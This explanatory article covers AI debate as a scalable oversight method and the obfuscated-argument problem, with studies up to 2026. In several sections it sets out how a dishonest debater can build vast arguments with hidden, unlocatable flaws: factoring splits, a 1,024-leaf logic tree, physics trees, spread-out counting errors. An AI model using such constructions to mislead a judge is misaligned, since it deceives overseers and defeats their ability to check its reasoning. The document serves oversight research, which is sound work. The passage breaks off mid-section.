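# Obfuscated arguments as a limit on checking AI reasoning step by step

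## How debate was meant to make long arguments checkable

AI debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a person who knows far less than either of them decides which one has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems. The verdict rewards one debater at the other's expense, and over many debates both should learn that the best way to win is to give a true answer and defend it well. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

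Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to use capable AI systems to help people supervise those same systems. Debate's most persistent problem is the obfuscated argument, a large argument for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are flawed and neither debater knows which ones. The problem stems from an assumption in the original proposal about how much the debaters can compute.

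### Too much to read

Training a system on a task requires someone to judge whether it did the task well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent makes many choices that could reasonably have gone otherwise, and it has to follow unstated rules. For instance, it should not compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then write up whichever is most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to check the full output for such faults.

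*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, describes how Robert Moses, who never held elected office, drafted laws for New York State and inserted a few key phrases that gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. If a language model drafted a law, very knowledgeable lawyers would have to check the entire text before anyone could trust it, and that work would yield feedback on only one training example.

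In both cases the fault is small and confined to one place, and a person could probably recognise it if somebody pointed it out. Nearly all the work is in finding the fault, so debate gives that task to a second AI system that is rewarded for finding it.

### Argument trees and a short debate

Suppose one debater splits a claim into subclaims that together establish it, then keeps splitting each subclaim in the same way until the pieces are small enough for a person to check. The result is an argument tree, and the pieces at the bottom are its leaves. The judge, who is a person or a model standing in for one, can check a leaf directly but cannot assess the whole tree, which may be far too big for anyone to read. A debate follows only one path through the tree, from the claim at the top to a single leaf.

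In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate their debate rules by asking how many primes there are up to 20. The right answer is eight, but the dishonest debater claims nine. Its argument includes the subclaim that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four from 11 to 20. That second count is correct (11, 13, 17 and 19), so the honest debater objects to the first, since there are only four primes up to 10.

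The next round concerns only that subclaim. To reach five, the dishonest debater claims that there are three primes up to 5, which is also correct, and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects to the two, so the judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10 and finds that only 7 is prime. The honest debater wins the round and the whole debate, though the judge never counted the primes up to 20.

The procedure works because if two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong too. The same holds each time a part is split further, so the honest debater can always find a wrong part to challenge. If a debater states the true total and splits it honestly, every part is correct, and an opponent who challenges one ends at a leaf that the judge finds correct.

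The only other place to hide an error is in how the claim is split into subclaims. In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the dishonest debater answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10. If the range had included 5, the subclaim would have been true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But the two subclaims would then have counted 5 twice, and the honest debater could have attacked the step from them to the total.

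Few real disputes are about counting. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a debate over a large set of changes to a computer program, which one AI system has written and the other reviews:

- The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input.
- The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
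- The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and says that the library does not behave that way.
- The author cites the library's documentation.
- The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

At that point the judge can look up the version number. Nobody has asked the judge to understand the program.

A leaf can even contain words the judge does not know. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate ends in a dispute over whether one statement about "functors" follows from three others that both debaters accept. Someone who knows basic mathematics but not what a functor is can still see that it follows. The researchers expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and they left the question of whether people are good at checking such inferences to experiments.

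Under these rules, a debater can defeat an argument by refuting a single subclaim. This works well when every step has to hold, but less well when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, because refuting any one piece proves little. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other debater has overstated it.

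One path through a tree is weak evidence by itself, and its value depends on who chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, in which an amateur who could not evaluate a single move learns something about two professionals by seeing which one wins. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opposing debater played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If a strong opponent has searched the tree for a bad leaf and the leaf it picked is sound, the judge has some reason to believe the tree has no bad leaves.

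### What the 2018 result proves

To find out how far such a procedure could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then looked at which questions H can settle as the debate gets longer.

With no debaters, H answers the question q by itself, and it can handle only questions that are easy to solve. If one debater may offer a statement x, H needs only to check it. That takes in the questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to verify, which complexity theorists call NP. If a second debater may reply with y, the first wins only when some x survives every possible reply, or in symbols:

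∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can answer the questions in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays small.

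The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. This means a limited judge can settle extremely hard questions if the debaters play perfectly. The proof takes two lines because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE question can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for all", and the debaters take turns filling in the chain.

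Counting primes shows how little work debate can leave for the judge. One such question is how many of the numbers with up to 1,000 binary digits (about 300 decimal digits) are prime. That range contains more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. The debaters halve it a thousand times. At each halving the judge checks an addition, and at the end the judge tests one number for primality.

The honest debater has a much harder job. In every round it must know which half contains the false count, which requires knowing the true count. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps on the order of the square root of the range, here roughly 10^150, which is more than any physical computer will ever complete. The theorem doesn't account for this computation because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power.

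An honest debater who can't tell which branch is false can only guess. If each fork has two branches and one is false, a debater who guesses at ten forks in a row reaches the false leaf in about one debate in a thousand, and loses the rest to a lying opponent. The debate over the very long proof also requires a debater to locate the error, because it opens with one debater naming Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 as the first mistake. A debater who knew only that the proof was wrong somewhere could not make that opening move.

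The assumption may not matter much for the primes, because a debater who cannot count them does not know the true total either and so has no knowledge for the debate to bring out. It causes problems when a debater can know by some other means that a conclusion is false but still cannot tell which subclaim is false.

Irving and colleagues said that their complexity results were only analogies and that their model assumed judges who never err and agents with unlimited computing power. They also treated their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, now describe the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power as too strong.

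*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debate experiments, concludes that if the honest debater has bounded resources, one can essentially trust only conclusions that those resources are enough to verify. In complexity theory terms, the problems debate can handle shrink from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which a judge who can make random choices checks a single written proof of manageable length.

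### Short reasoning for an AI, long reasoning for a person

Nobody expected to build debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano write that the hope was instead that a trained system might have clever internal representations. These would let it solve problems in a few steps even when the solution would be astronomically long if written out in terms a person can follow. The debaters would then spell out only the parts in dispute.

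In this picture, every piece of AI reasoning has two versions. The AI-judgeable version is short because its steps rely on concepts and rules of thumb that the system learned in training. The human-judgeable version spells these out until a person can check each step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the system may have condensed its entire training data into an efficient heuristic, so a full justification might be about as long as the data.

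Debate promised to make a long argument checkable without writing it out in full. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation would have a million steps. In a debate with two levels, the first debater writes down the 1,000 steps and the second picks one. The first then expands that step into 1,000 smaller ones, the second picks again, and the judge reads only that last small step. The debate takes 2,000 written steps instead of a million. With a third level, it takes 3,000 instead of a billion. For this to work, the second debater must pick the right step each time.

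All this assumes that a version humans can judge exists. The assumption is based on factored cognition, an idea that *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits to the research group Ought. In factored cognition, a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. Barnes explained the extreme form to Filan with the example of choosing a holiday when you can pass questions to copies of yourself. One copy looks up flights, another compares climates, a third finds out whether your passport will be ready, and each can call on further copies. As Barnes and Christiano use the term, the factored cognition hypothesis is that some tree of such questions, however large, would reach the answer for a substantial share of what an AI system knows.

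There is a reasonable argument that such a tree must exist. Human judgement and whatever the AI does are both computations, and according to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which is widely held in computer science, any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts this argument but points out that a polynomial slowdown can still make the human version far too long for the AI to produce.

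The hypothesis looks safest for logic and calculation. It is less secure for knowledge gained from a great many examples. A debater may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the data the debater had seen, and Barnes told Filan that she did not see how a debate could check this without going back through the data. Human experts have a similar problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer far more often than they can, in reasonable time, write an argument that would show a layperson that this confidence is justified.

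Even when the long version of an argument exists, the short version may not represent it well. An expert's reasons for an answer can be structured quite differently from any argument a layperson could follow, and the same may be true of an AI system. An AI debater can then be confident that its opponent's conclusion is false but unable to identify which branch of the opponent's argument tree to attack.

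## What an obfuscated argument is

Barnes and Christiano named this situation in December 2020, though Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier. In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano also observed that a dishonest debater can often create the difficulty in ordinary language, with an argument that is hard to tell from an honest one.

Their definition begins with two debaters who both know that a conclusion is false. An argument for that conclusion is obfuscated if it meets three conditions:

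- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to find a flaw by going through it in a simple way, for example by picking a branch at random at every fork.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say of each step that there is a small chance it is wrong.

If a tenth of the steps were flawed, a debater who checked thirty at random would find a flaw about 96% of the time. If the argument had only thirty steps, the judge could read them all. And if the honest debater knew which step was wrong, it could direct the debate to that step, as in the debate about the primes up to 20.

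The third condition depends on the debaters' abilities, so an argument that is obfuscated for one pair may be an ordinary bad argument for a more capable pair. In Li and colleagues' description, the dishonest debater can efficiently produce an argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute.

### The honest argument it resembles

Now suppose the conclusion is true and both debaters know it. The honest debater's argument may also be very long and conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one step fails. Other arguments still hold if one step fails. Li and colleagues, for example, discuss a claim that people would accept if most of the correct published papers on the subject supported it. If 66 out of 99 papers do, removing any one of them still leaves a majority.

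The dishonest debater cannot point to a flaw in the honest argument, because there isn't one. It can still claim that an argument this long must contain a mistake, even though it cannot say where.

In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too high. Any step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost always correct if it is obfuscated. Suppose one step in 1,000 is flawed. A judge who checks 100 different steps at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, in which case the check can't distinguish the argument from a sound one.

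Barnes and Christiano looked for another feature that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They considered whether the steps differ from the way the debater actually reached its conclusion, but this is often also true when an honest expert explains an answer to a layperson. Length and conjunctive structure don't distinguish them either, since honest arguments can have both.

An expert may well find an obfuscated argument suspicious. One reader proposed a further debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but replied that the suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge, and expected the reasons to be hard to defend. For example, an expert who has worked through many physics problems may just feel that a certain approach makes things messy.

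The honest debater could get around the problem by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument. The opponent's failure to name a flaw would then count in the argument's favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe the problem as one where the honest debater cannot do this. It may be that the opponent really could have missed a flaw, or that the honest debater does not know whether the opponent could have. The honest debater may also know that the opponent would have found any flaw, but only from long experience that it cannot convey in a debate.

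### Knowing that there is a flaw without knowing where

In arithmetic, we can be certain that an error exists without knowing where it is. One example is the claim that 91 is prime. By a theorem of Fermat's, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, for any prime p other than 2. So if 91 were prime, 2^90 would leave remainder 1 when divided by 91.

Nobody has to write out 2^90, which has 28 digits. It is enough to keep squaring and to carry only the remainder forward:

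- 2^2 leaves 4
- 2^4 leaves 16
- 2^8 leaves 74, because 16 × 16 = 256 = 2 × 91 + 74
- 2^16 leaves 16, because 74 × 74 = 5,476 = 60 × 91 + 16
- 2^32 leaves 74
- 2^64 leaves 16

Since 90 = 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, we can find the remainder of 2^90 by multiplying 16 × 16 × 74 × 4. The product is 75,776, which leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91. Therefore 91 is not prime. The calculation shows this without finding its factors, 7 and 13.

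Suppose a dishonest debater now defends the claim that 91 is prime with two subclaims: no number from 2 to 5 divides 91, and no number from 6 to 9 divides it. Together these would prove the claim, because if 91 were a product of two smaller numbers, one of them would have to be less than 10 (10 × 10 is more than 91). The remainder of 64 proves that at least one subclaim is false, but the opponent can't tell from it which one to challenge.

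Here the opponent can try the eight divisions and find 7. With a large enough number, trying the divisions becomes impossible, while the remainder test stays quick. The test is conclusive only when the remainder differs from 1, since 341 leaves remainder 1 even though it equals 11 × 31. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about large numbers with a related but more reliable test, Miller–Rabin.

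### A number too large to factor

Barnes and Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a published number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such numbers. The security of RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, citing a primality test T that found the number to be composite. The debater supports T by claiming that a lemma L is true and that L implies T is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

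The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. It picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true. The honest debater can reply only that at least one of the claims must be wrong. (Both are wrong if X happens to lie between the two factors.)

Anyone who could reliably say which one fails could factor RSA-2048. The smaller of its two factors has at most 1,024 binary digits, so someone who could always pick the half of the range that contains this factor could find it by halving the range only 1,024 times.

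The dishonest debater can make the same reply to the honest argument. It says that its own argument shows there are no factors, so the lemma must either be false or fail to support the test, but that it does not know which. If both debaters keep expanding their arguments, each argument ends in statements that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the dishonest debater divides the range of numbers into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. When its opponent challenges an interval, the debater divides that one up too. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes, at most two of the intervals contain a factor, so all the other claims are true. A claim about a single number is easy to judge because it takes one division, but there are far too many such claims to check them all.

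Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would make a real debate fail, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be a reason to believe the proof, while failure to find a factor is no reason to believe that there are none. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof would not be very long. A judge could learn to recognise dishonest arguments of this type and disallow them.

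The two researchers are concerned with arguments that lack such an obvious sign. They point out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### One false step among 1,024

Another of their examples uses only elementary logic. A debater wants to defend a false statement F, and it has a supply of other statements that neither debater can settle, each about as likely to be true as false. It picks one of these, A, and makes two claims:

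(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

The arrow means "if A, then F", which in logic is false only when A is true and F is false. The two claims together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims is false, which is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true.

The debater then defends each claim with two more, using new statements B and C:

(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

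Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply claim 1, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply claim 2, so an opponent cannot object to how the argument splits. One of these four claims must be false, and which one depends on A, B and C.

| Case | False leaf | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A true, C true | 2.1 | C is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
| A true, C false | 2.2 | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, but A ⇒ F is false |
| A false, B true | 1.1 | B is true, but A is false |
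| A false, B false | 1.2 | B ⇒ A is true, but A is false |

The other three leaves are always true. When A is true, 1.1 and 1.2 are both true because they end in a true statement, whatever comes before the arrow. When A is false, 2.1 and 2.2 are both true for the same reason, since they end in A ⇒ F, which is true. The other leaf in the pair that contains the false one is also true. In the top row, for instance, 2.2 is true because the part before its main arrow is 2.1, which is false. If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one.

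The awkward form of these leaves keeps the number of errors down. With the pair that Barnes and Christiano use, a true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim splits into one true and one false, so exactly one leaf is false however often the debater repeats the step. If the debater instead split A into the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, and A were true but B false, the split would add a false leaf to a branch with no errors.

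Each new level doubles the number of leaves. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, built from 1,023 unsettled statements, and only one leaf is false. As far as anyone can tell, each leaf is about 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

This makes it hard for the honest debater even to tell the judge what it knows. If it gives every leaf a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false, and the judge treats the leaves as independent, the judge will calculate a 37 per cent chance that they are all true, even though the honest debater knows that at least one is false.

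Barnes and Christiano had a rule for such cases, called conditioning. When debaters give probabilities for a series of claims by one debater, each probability assumes that this debater's earlier claims were right. For example, the honest debater says that claim 1 has a 50 per cent chance of being true and that claim 2 has no chance if claim 1 is true. With 1,024 leaves, the honest debater raises the probability of error from 1 in 1,024 for the first leaf to certainty for the last. The judge then learns that, according to the honest debater, the argument must fail somewhere. But a dishonest debater can assign the same probabilities to the leaves of a sound argument.

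The logic example explains the judge's role less convincingly. A debater who could settle A would know which half of the tree contains the error, and could find the false leaf by settling ten such statements. So the debaters must be unable to settle these statements, but the judge has to decide leaves built from them. The factoring argument avoids this difficulty because anyone with a computer can test whether a single number is a factor, even though nobody can tell whether a huge range of numbers contains one.

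Barnes and Christiano describe a looser method for questions in ordinary language, including the physics problems they studied. The debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false would help to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or can assume many false claims, which make it easy to defend another false one.

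An obfuscated argument can also contain several errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which both debaters know the correct total for a large range. They can count small blocks exactly, but for ranges of intermediate size they have only an estimate that is right on average. Suppose the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. It estimates the two halves and adjusts both figures equally until they add up to its claim, so each half is 4 too high on average. If it splits the range further in the same way, the quarters are 2 too high on average and the eighths are 1 too high.

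When the debate reaches a block small enough to count, the claim about that block is probably correct, because there may be a million blocks and, if the estimates are fairly accurate, roughly 8 errors in the whole argument.

It is unclear how often someone could build such an argument outside number theory. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* commented that the builder has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy with factors but may often be hard elsewhere, and perhaps recognisably hard. A reply suggested that weak versions are common. When the task is to find the best example of something, a debater may offer an answer that it knows more work would improve. An opponent with more resources can usually expose this by finding a better one. A search for factors is different because the gap between having nothing and having a factor is so wide.

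### Lies, evasion, ambiguity and misleading truths

A debater that tells a plain lie states something it knows to be false. Barnes and colleagues assume that the two debaters are copies of one system and know the same things, so the opponent also knows the statement is false and can challenge it. An obfuscated argument may contain no statement that the debater knows to be false, apart from its conclusion. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, the dishonest debater believes each leaf is very probably true.

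Evasion was common in the team's early debates, in which people wrote free text. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether a water level would stay the same if the ice in a floating iceberg had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections had been answered.

The team responded with structured debate, in which each new round covers only one claim and the objection to it. The debate about primes has this format.

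Someone then has to choose which disagreement to pursue. Barnes told Filan that a judge would only be guessing, whereas the debaters know which line of attack will end in a visible mistake. Under the later rules, a debater loses a small part of its score each time it makes this choice. An honest debater regains what it lost when it reaches the flaw, but a dishonest debater searching a sound argument keeps losing points without finding one.

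A debater can exploit ambiguity by claiming both X and that X implies Y, when X is true in one sense but implies Y only in another sense, in which X is false. The debater then uses whichever sense supports the claim being challenged.

In a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water and the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but not if it means the ice and the air together. The water spills only if the combined displacement increases.

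Cross-examination deals with this by saving a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose the meaning that would help its side. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks the claim that is false under that meaning, and if they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In the debate about primes, asking what "between 5 and 10" meant was a cross-examination. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate can take the place of the copy.

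A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true. Structured debate by itself makes this worse, because the honest debater has to pick a claim to attack and every claim is correct. The team therefore added to each round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers so far. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and explain why the claims do not support the conclusion. This would not help in the logic example, because the claims at each level do imply the one above.

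A debater with an obfuscated argument can follow all of these rules by stating its claims plainly, keeping one meaning for each term, and making sure that each group of subclaims implies the claim it supports. If an honest debater knows which step is wrong, the rules help them show it to the judge. Otherwise, they have to guess and are penalized for guessing.

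## What experiments with debate have shown

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while running debates between people. Debaters who knew physics argued over physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the subject. The debaters stood in for two AI systems, and the judges for the person supervising them. The debaters played to win, and when a dishonest trick worked, the team changed the rules to stop it. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

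### Physics questions before lay judges

The first judges, whom the team hired online, often judged badly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. A debate that fails for that reason reveals little about debate itself. The team therefore gave applicants five critical reasoning questions and a physics quiz that was much easier than the problems under debate. It accepted only people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one of the physics quiz questions wrong. Such people could follow an argument but were unlikely to work out the answer themselves.

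Some problems were also ambiguous, so the team let debaters ask a "question-definer" what a problem meant, to avoid debates about wording. This person knew about as much physics as a judge and saw neither the debate nor the answer.

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three problems, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The iceberg problem is to work out what happens to the water level when floating icebergs with different things inside them melt. A physicist can explain briefly why the level does not change when an iceberg with a large air bubble melts in fresh water. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces as much water as the ice weighs. The ice melts into that same weight of water, which exactly fills the space the iceberg took up below the surface.

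Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the water level rises when a floating iceberg melts, which would be true if the iceberg displaced less than its own weight of water. To argue that it does, the debater divides the rough underside of the ice into a thousand patches, gives a figure for how hard the water pushes on each, and adds these up to a total that is too low. The honest debater knows the total is too low because the iceberg would sink further if the water did not carry its full weight. But it would have to work out the depth and angle of every patch to say which figures are wrong.

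In the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published, it was unclear at every early fork which half contained the mistake. They saw no easy way to find it other than checking every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. One reader noticed that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball problem were the same as those of someone who knew only that the claim was false and spread the doubt equally over its parts.

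The honest arguments were also long. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial honest trees for comparison, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. In another honest tree, for a problem called "Three bergs", only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those nodes, because whoever wrote it had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. Fixing this meant going back to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

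In the two partial trees, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Small differences like this compound over many steps. A debater who gives each of 30 independent steps a 96 per cent chance of being right gives the whole argument only a 29 per cent chance.

To favour the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The figure follows from the way they scored probabilities. If a claim really has a 98 per cent chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will prefer the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. The team instead used a rule that punishes overconfidence heavily. Under a logarithmic rule of this type, suppose the honest debater gives a leaf 99.9 per cent and the opponent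 gives it 96:

- If the leaf is true, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04.
- If it is false, the honest debater loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7.

The honest debater comes out ahead only if the judge thinks the leaf is more than about 98.9 per cent likely to be true (3.7/(3.7 + 0.04)). Few people can tell a 99 per cent chance from a 96 per cent chance on a point of physics they have just learned about.

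These worked examples don't show how often debate fails. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can produce obfuscated arguments. They had written several, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at producing them with practice. She was pessimistic herself but did not think other people should necessarily be convinced. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically, so nobody knows how often a physicist new to the iceberg tree would find the mistake.

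Barnes pointed out that people may be worse than AI systems at building these arguments, so such a test could also make the problem look smaller than it is. How easy the arguments are to spot may also depend on the subject. Barnes told Filan that she might notice a fishy argument in mechanics, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable one looks like.

### From hidden texts to visible answers

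Most later experiments used language models as debaters and measured how often the judge reached the right verdict. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

Early tests relied heavily on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read the passage but the judge could not. Debate beat consultancy in both studies. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, and reported smaller gains. Reviewing this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest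 that some of the early benefit came from debaters supplying evidence the judge lacked. A debater who has the passage can usually show where an opponent has misread it, so experiments with hidden passages are a poor test of how debate handles errors that nobody can find.

In an experiment that Elasky and colleagues published in May 2026, one model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, which could see everything, judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving every solution.

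| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge also checked solutions itself less often. With gpt-oss, reviewers found that the judge had verified the solution in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31 per cent under debate, where it summarised the critic's opinion instead. Where debate did help, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather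 than from later rebuttals.

Five pairs are too few to establish why debate helps some judges. In May, the same researchers found that the judge's raw capability did not predict the result. In June, they rewrote the work as *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adding mathematics problems and attributing the difference to whether the judge is above a threshold of capability.

Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their setup. A critic can refute a program by giving one input on which it fails, or a puzzle solution by giving one grid it gets wrong, and the judge can see the whole solution. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions. The scores don't show whether such a critic believed the solution was correct or suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and only the second case would resemble obfuscation. The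 experiment therefore measures the judge's accuracy but does not test flaws that critics can't locate.

A judge who can check a few facts may do worse than one who can check none. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a forum post, reports debates before a judge model with 70 billion parameters that could ask a fixed number of checking questions. The dishonest debater won 1.9 per cent of debates when the judge could ask nothing, 8.8 per cent with one question, 9.4 per cent with two and 5.3 per cent with five. Each figure comes from 318 debates. With twenty questions the dishonest debater won none, but in only 39 debates, and a debater who wins 1.9 per cent of the time would lose 39 in a row nearly half the time. So there is better evidence that a few questions make the judge worse than that twenty make it better. Perhaps a judge who has confirmed one or two facts trusts the rest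 too readily, although win rates alone can't show that.

### Human judges with AI debaters

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) again used people as judges, in a much larger experiment made up of five studies with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

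After reading one debate, participants chose the correct one of two statements 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent beforehand. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. Groups of judges whose votes carried different weights did best, improving from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but they were still wrong about a third of the time.

The researchers also say that the benefit carries over to related claims the debate did not cover. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but they report a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of an effect.

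When models acted as judges, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop was not statistically significant. When panels of similar models discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

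These debates show that a short exchange can correct a mistaken belief, at least when an AI system argues for a documented fact. Carro and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy. Their debaters defended assigned statements in a few hundred words, with no large argument tree in which an error could go unnoticed.

### What happens when debaters train

A debater that trains against a judge has many more chances to find arguments the judge can't handle. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain from training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained models to debate copies of themselves on QuALITY questions and assigned each side an answer to defend.

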